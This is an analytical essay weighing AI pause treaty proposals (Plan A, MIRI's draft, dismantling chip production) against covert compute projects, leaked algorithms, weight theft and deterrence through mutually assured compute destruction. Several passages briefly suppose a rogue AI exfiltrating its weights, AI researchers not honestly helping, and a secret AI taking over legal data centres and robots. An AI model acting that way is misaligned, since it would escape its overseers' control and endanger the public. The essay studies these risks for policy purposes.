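### Algorithms leak even if chips don't

A secret project can use published research, and Plan A requires developers to publish theirs. If algorithms become 1.4 times as efficient each year, then after ten years they make up for a 30-fold shortage of chips, and the project can do what a leading laboratory could do just before the deal. At the historical rate of threefold a year, this would take about three years. The ten-year delay is therefore plausible only if the agreement greatly slows algorithmic progress.

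The plan acknowledges this. It says that algorithms are information and hard to stop from spreading, and it aims for most legal progress to come from more compute, which a secret project can't copy. Regulators would also steer developers towards methods that work only at very large scale or only on particular hardware. And a company that has to publish its discoveries has less to gain from making them.

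That last mechanism looks weak to me, because being first with an idea is an advantage even if rivals can read about it a month later. At least one author seems to agree. According to a commenter on the AI Futures Project announcement, Dean conceded in a podcast interview that slowing algorithmic progress has to depend mostly on regulation, and that transparency can't be trusted to do it alone.

Another commenter wants the opposite policy, with legal penalties for sharing advances in machine learning, as governments once restricted knowledge about military radar. A member of the team replied that this might help but would also make it harder for the public to judge whether AI systems are safe. Another reader's objection seems stronger to me. If American and Chinese officials were stationed in each other's laboratories, both governments would learn of any very efficient new method, and they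 are the two parties best able to run it in secret. Secrecy keeps a discovery from criminals and small states but does little to stop cheating by those with the most hidden chips.

MIRI's draft avoids some of this by banning the research. If the ban works, a secret project has to make its own discoveries with its few chips and staff. But inspectors may not know if the ban is failing, because nobody is publishing the results. With Plan A's transparency, regulators can at least see how fast legal methods are improving, and so estimate roughly what a hidden project could do with a given number of chips.

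### Starting a year from the finish

The delay is proportional to the work left, so the date of the agreement matters as much as the number of hidden chips. Under the paper's rule, a project with a 30-fold disadvantage would take 32 years to finish if it had three years of work left, and less than three years if it had three months left.

One of the authors has made a similar argument for starting the deal early. Covert projects become much more worrying if it begins after AI systems have automated most of the programming work in AI research. In the story, the deal begins about a year before that point, which the author thinks is good enough, though earlier would be better. The author also expects governments to be more willing to act later, when AI's effects are more obvious, so they may become ready to make a deal just as scarce compute stops being enough to hold back covert projects.

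A secret project could also skip most of the work by stealing a finished model. By the mid-2030s in Plan A, licensed data centres hold many copies of models as capable as the best human experts. Alexander says the plan would limit these sites' outgoing connections so severely that sending out a model's weights would take decades, and guards would search people for storage devices. These precautions protect against an outside thief or a rogue AI, but they seem weaker against the government that owns the models, which may have held copies before the rules took effect.

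### A delay has to be long enough for something

A ten-year delay is useful only if people finish something in that time, and Plan A's purpose for it is to solve alignment. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez that human researchers probably couldn't do this in a decade, but that a billion AI researchers, each thinking 100 times as fast as a person, might do it in a few years if they were honestly helping. Overall, Kokotajlo thinks the problem won't be solved in time, and the estimated chance of a catastrophe is about 15 per cent even if governments adopt the plan.

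Alexander gives two other reasons to hurry. The first is that agreements break down over time. The main nuclear arms treaties between Washington and Moscow lasted a few decades, and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years. The second is that chips and methods will keep improving until someone could train a dangerous AI on a university department's equipment, at which point no inspection regime would work.

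All of this makes a halt lasting decades look fragile. If a well-supplied secret project needs between five and 20 years, it could finish during the halt unless inspectors find it. Plan A would face the same problem if alignment proved harder than its authors hope, because the plan would then allow the pause to continue indefinitely.

They answer that finding a secret project gets easier over time. By 2040 in their story, reliable lie detectors and better monitoring have made everyone confident that no such project exists. A reply on behalf of the team puts the chance of such lie detectors during a pause at about two-thirds, and adds that the plan's overall merits don't depend on them. The team also thinks inspectors would very probably find a project of that size anyway.

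Hidden hardware also wears out. A commenter on the announcement estimates that AI chips mostly fail after about five years of use. If a tenth of the remaining chips failed each year, 500,000 would shrink to about 157,000 in 11 years. A state that could smuggle in replacements would avoid this decline, but each shipment would risk detection. Chip failure seems to be one of the better reasons to think a long halt might hold, provided that inspectors control new production.

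### How legal compute changes the danger

The danger from a hidden cluster depends on how much compute everyone else has. Tom Davidson writes in a Forethought post that legal compute in Plan A grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. If the world starts with 200 million H100e, a hidden cluster of 500,000 would fall from 0.25 per cent of the world's compute to 0.0025 per cent by 2033. If its owner did produce a powerful AI, that AI would face many other powerful AIs and the industries they had built.

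Some critics would prefer that governments destroy most AI chips, the factories that make them and the machines that equip the factories. One of Plan A's authors replied that this might be as good as Plan A or better, but would make hidden chips more valuable. Under Plan A, a project with 100,000 hidden chips gains little strategic advantage. If governments destroyed the supply instead, the same project might improve its methods 10- to 100-fold by 2040 while negotiators argued, and then be a few years from superintelligence with no serious competitor.

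| | MIRI's draft treaty | Plan A | Dismantling the chip industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal training | Up to 10^24 FLOP | Up to a rising ceiling on ability | Little or none |
| Legal chips | Monitored, and mostly running existing models | Growing about 10,000-fold by 2040 | Mostly destroyed |
| 100,000 hidden H100s | Could exceed the cap 860-fold in 100 days | 0.05% of the starting stock | Perhaps the largest AI project anywhere |
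| If the deal collapses | Remaining chips can return to training | Vastly more chips than before, unless someone destroys them | 10 to 20 years to rebuild, by one supporter's estimate |

The supporter of dismantling who gave that last estimate replied that even a very capable secret AI would need factories and robots before it could threaten anyone, and that in a world without advanced computing, people would see these being built. In Plan A, by contrast, the same AI could try to take over some of the huge legal data centres and the robots around them.

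Davidson argues in more detail against allowing large amounts of legal compute, calling it dry tinder. If ten times the compute makes an intelligence explosion five times as fast, a collapse of the deal in 2033 would make it 25 times as fast as it would have been without Plan A. A collapse in 2040 would make it about 600 times as fast, so a process that might have taken a year could be over in a day. Developers would also have published algorithms that regulators had forbidden them to use, and a defector could switch to those at once.

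A government that seized 1 per cent of the world's legal compute in 2033 would hold 200 million H100e, 400 times as much as the project under the dam. Growth in legal compute lets an agreement tolerate more hidden chips, but the agreement then depends on nobody misusing the chips that inspectors can see.

Davidson would rather hold compute steady and let methods improve slowly, at least at first. The main drawback is that AI made more capable with extra compute is probably safer than AI made more capable with new methods, for instance because its reasoning is easier to read. The other big drawback is that new methods can leak to secret projects, since software, unlike hardware, spreads. Davidson's reason for starting this way is that governments can easily add data centres later if the approach proves unsafe, but would be very reluctant to destroy ones they had already built. I find that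 persuasive, though the approach makes finding hidden chips much more urgent. MIRI's draft is closer to this position than to Plan A, but it is also meant to freeze methods.

Another commenter argues that a ban on training should also restrict research on more efficient chips, because if engineers kept improving chips during a long pause, the race would restart with far better hardware.

### What happens to a cheat

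Governments might refrain from hiding chips because they expect to get caught. Let G be what a cheat gains if nobody stops it, L what it loses if somebody does, d the chance of detection and r the chance that the others then act effectively. Cheating doesn't pay if

d × r × L > (1 − d × r) × G

A supporter of dismantling the chip industry thinks spies would have a better than 70 per cent chance of exposing a covert project, and that other states would then very probably bomb it. If the chance of exposure is 70 per cent and the response is certain, a punishment less than half as large as the prize is enough to deter. If there is only a 30 per cent chance that other states would respond, the punishment has to be almost four times as large as the prize. It is hard to think of a punishment that large when the prize might be lasting military dominance.

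Plan A's response to open defection is mutually assured compute destruction, which resembles the threat to sabotage rivals' AI projects that Hendrycks and colleagues proposed in 2025. The United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, and its chips would stop working unless China regularly sent coded messages. China would put its own data centres in Canada on the same terms. Each side could then cripple the other's AI industry within hours, which would return the world to roughly the balance of power before the deal.

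Davidson doubts that governments would go through with it. Fear of retaliation deters countries from launching a nuclear attack, but here it would deter them from punishing a cheat, because a country that destroyed the cheat's data centres would lose its own. To prevent quick rebuilding, it would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by then would make up most of the economy.

China would have a further reason to hesitate, because both countries would fall back on stored chips and, by Davidson's figures, the ratio of Chinese to American compute would drop from about 1:2 to 1:10. Davidson suggests letting highly reliable AI systems order the strikes without human approval. That would make the threat more believable, but a false alarm could then destroy much of the world economy. The plan also exists because people don't yet trust AI with decisions like that.

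Destroying every data centre in two countries over one hidden site would be absurdly out of proportion, so the threat to do it won't deter anyone from hiding chips, and a covert project calls for a different response. A commenter on the announcement expects most cheating to be quiet, deniable and always just below the level that would provoke retaliation. The commenter also notes that the authors concede a cheat could hide forbidden research inside work that monitors have approved.

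Attacking only the hidden site would do the attacker much less economic harm, so the threat is easier to believe. It would still mean bombing the territory of a nuclear power based on intelligence that might be wrong. Under MIRI's draft, governments would start with sanctions and visa bans, which they could use while they suspect a violation but can't yet prove it.

### Whether governments would want to cheat

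The best protection would be a government that doesn't want a secret project. The supporter of dismantling expects governments not to want one, because countries willing to dismantle their own chip industries would have to be afraid of AI, and few others could hide 100,000 chips.

Another commenter answered that fear isn't enough, because each country can gain an advantage over the other from an AI slightly more powerful than the agreed limit. If both decide AI is more dangerous, they will agree on a lower limit, and each will still be tempted to exceed it slightly. The supporter replied that countries sometimes keep their word even when cheating would benefit them.

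Both are partly right. Fear removes the temptation to build an AI so powerful that its owner would lose control of it, which is what MIRI most wants to prevent, but governments would still be tempted to get a year ahead at a level they consider safe. A government that did this repeatedly could approach the dangerous level in small steps that each looked acceptable.

The incentives also depend on who is ahead. Alexander expects China to welcome a deal because it is behind and would gain from an enforced tie. For the same reason, a leader that has given up its advantage may later regret it. Davidson points out that beliefs about the danger can also change, because presidents leave office and public support fades. A less cautious government would then inherit any chips that a cautious one hid as insurance in 2029.
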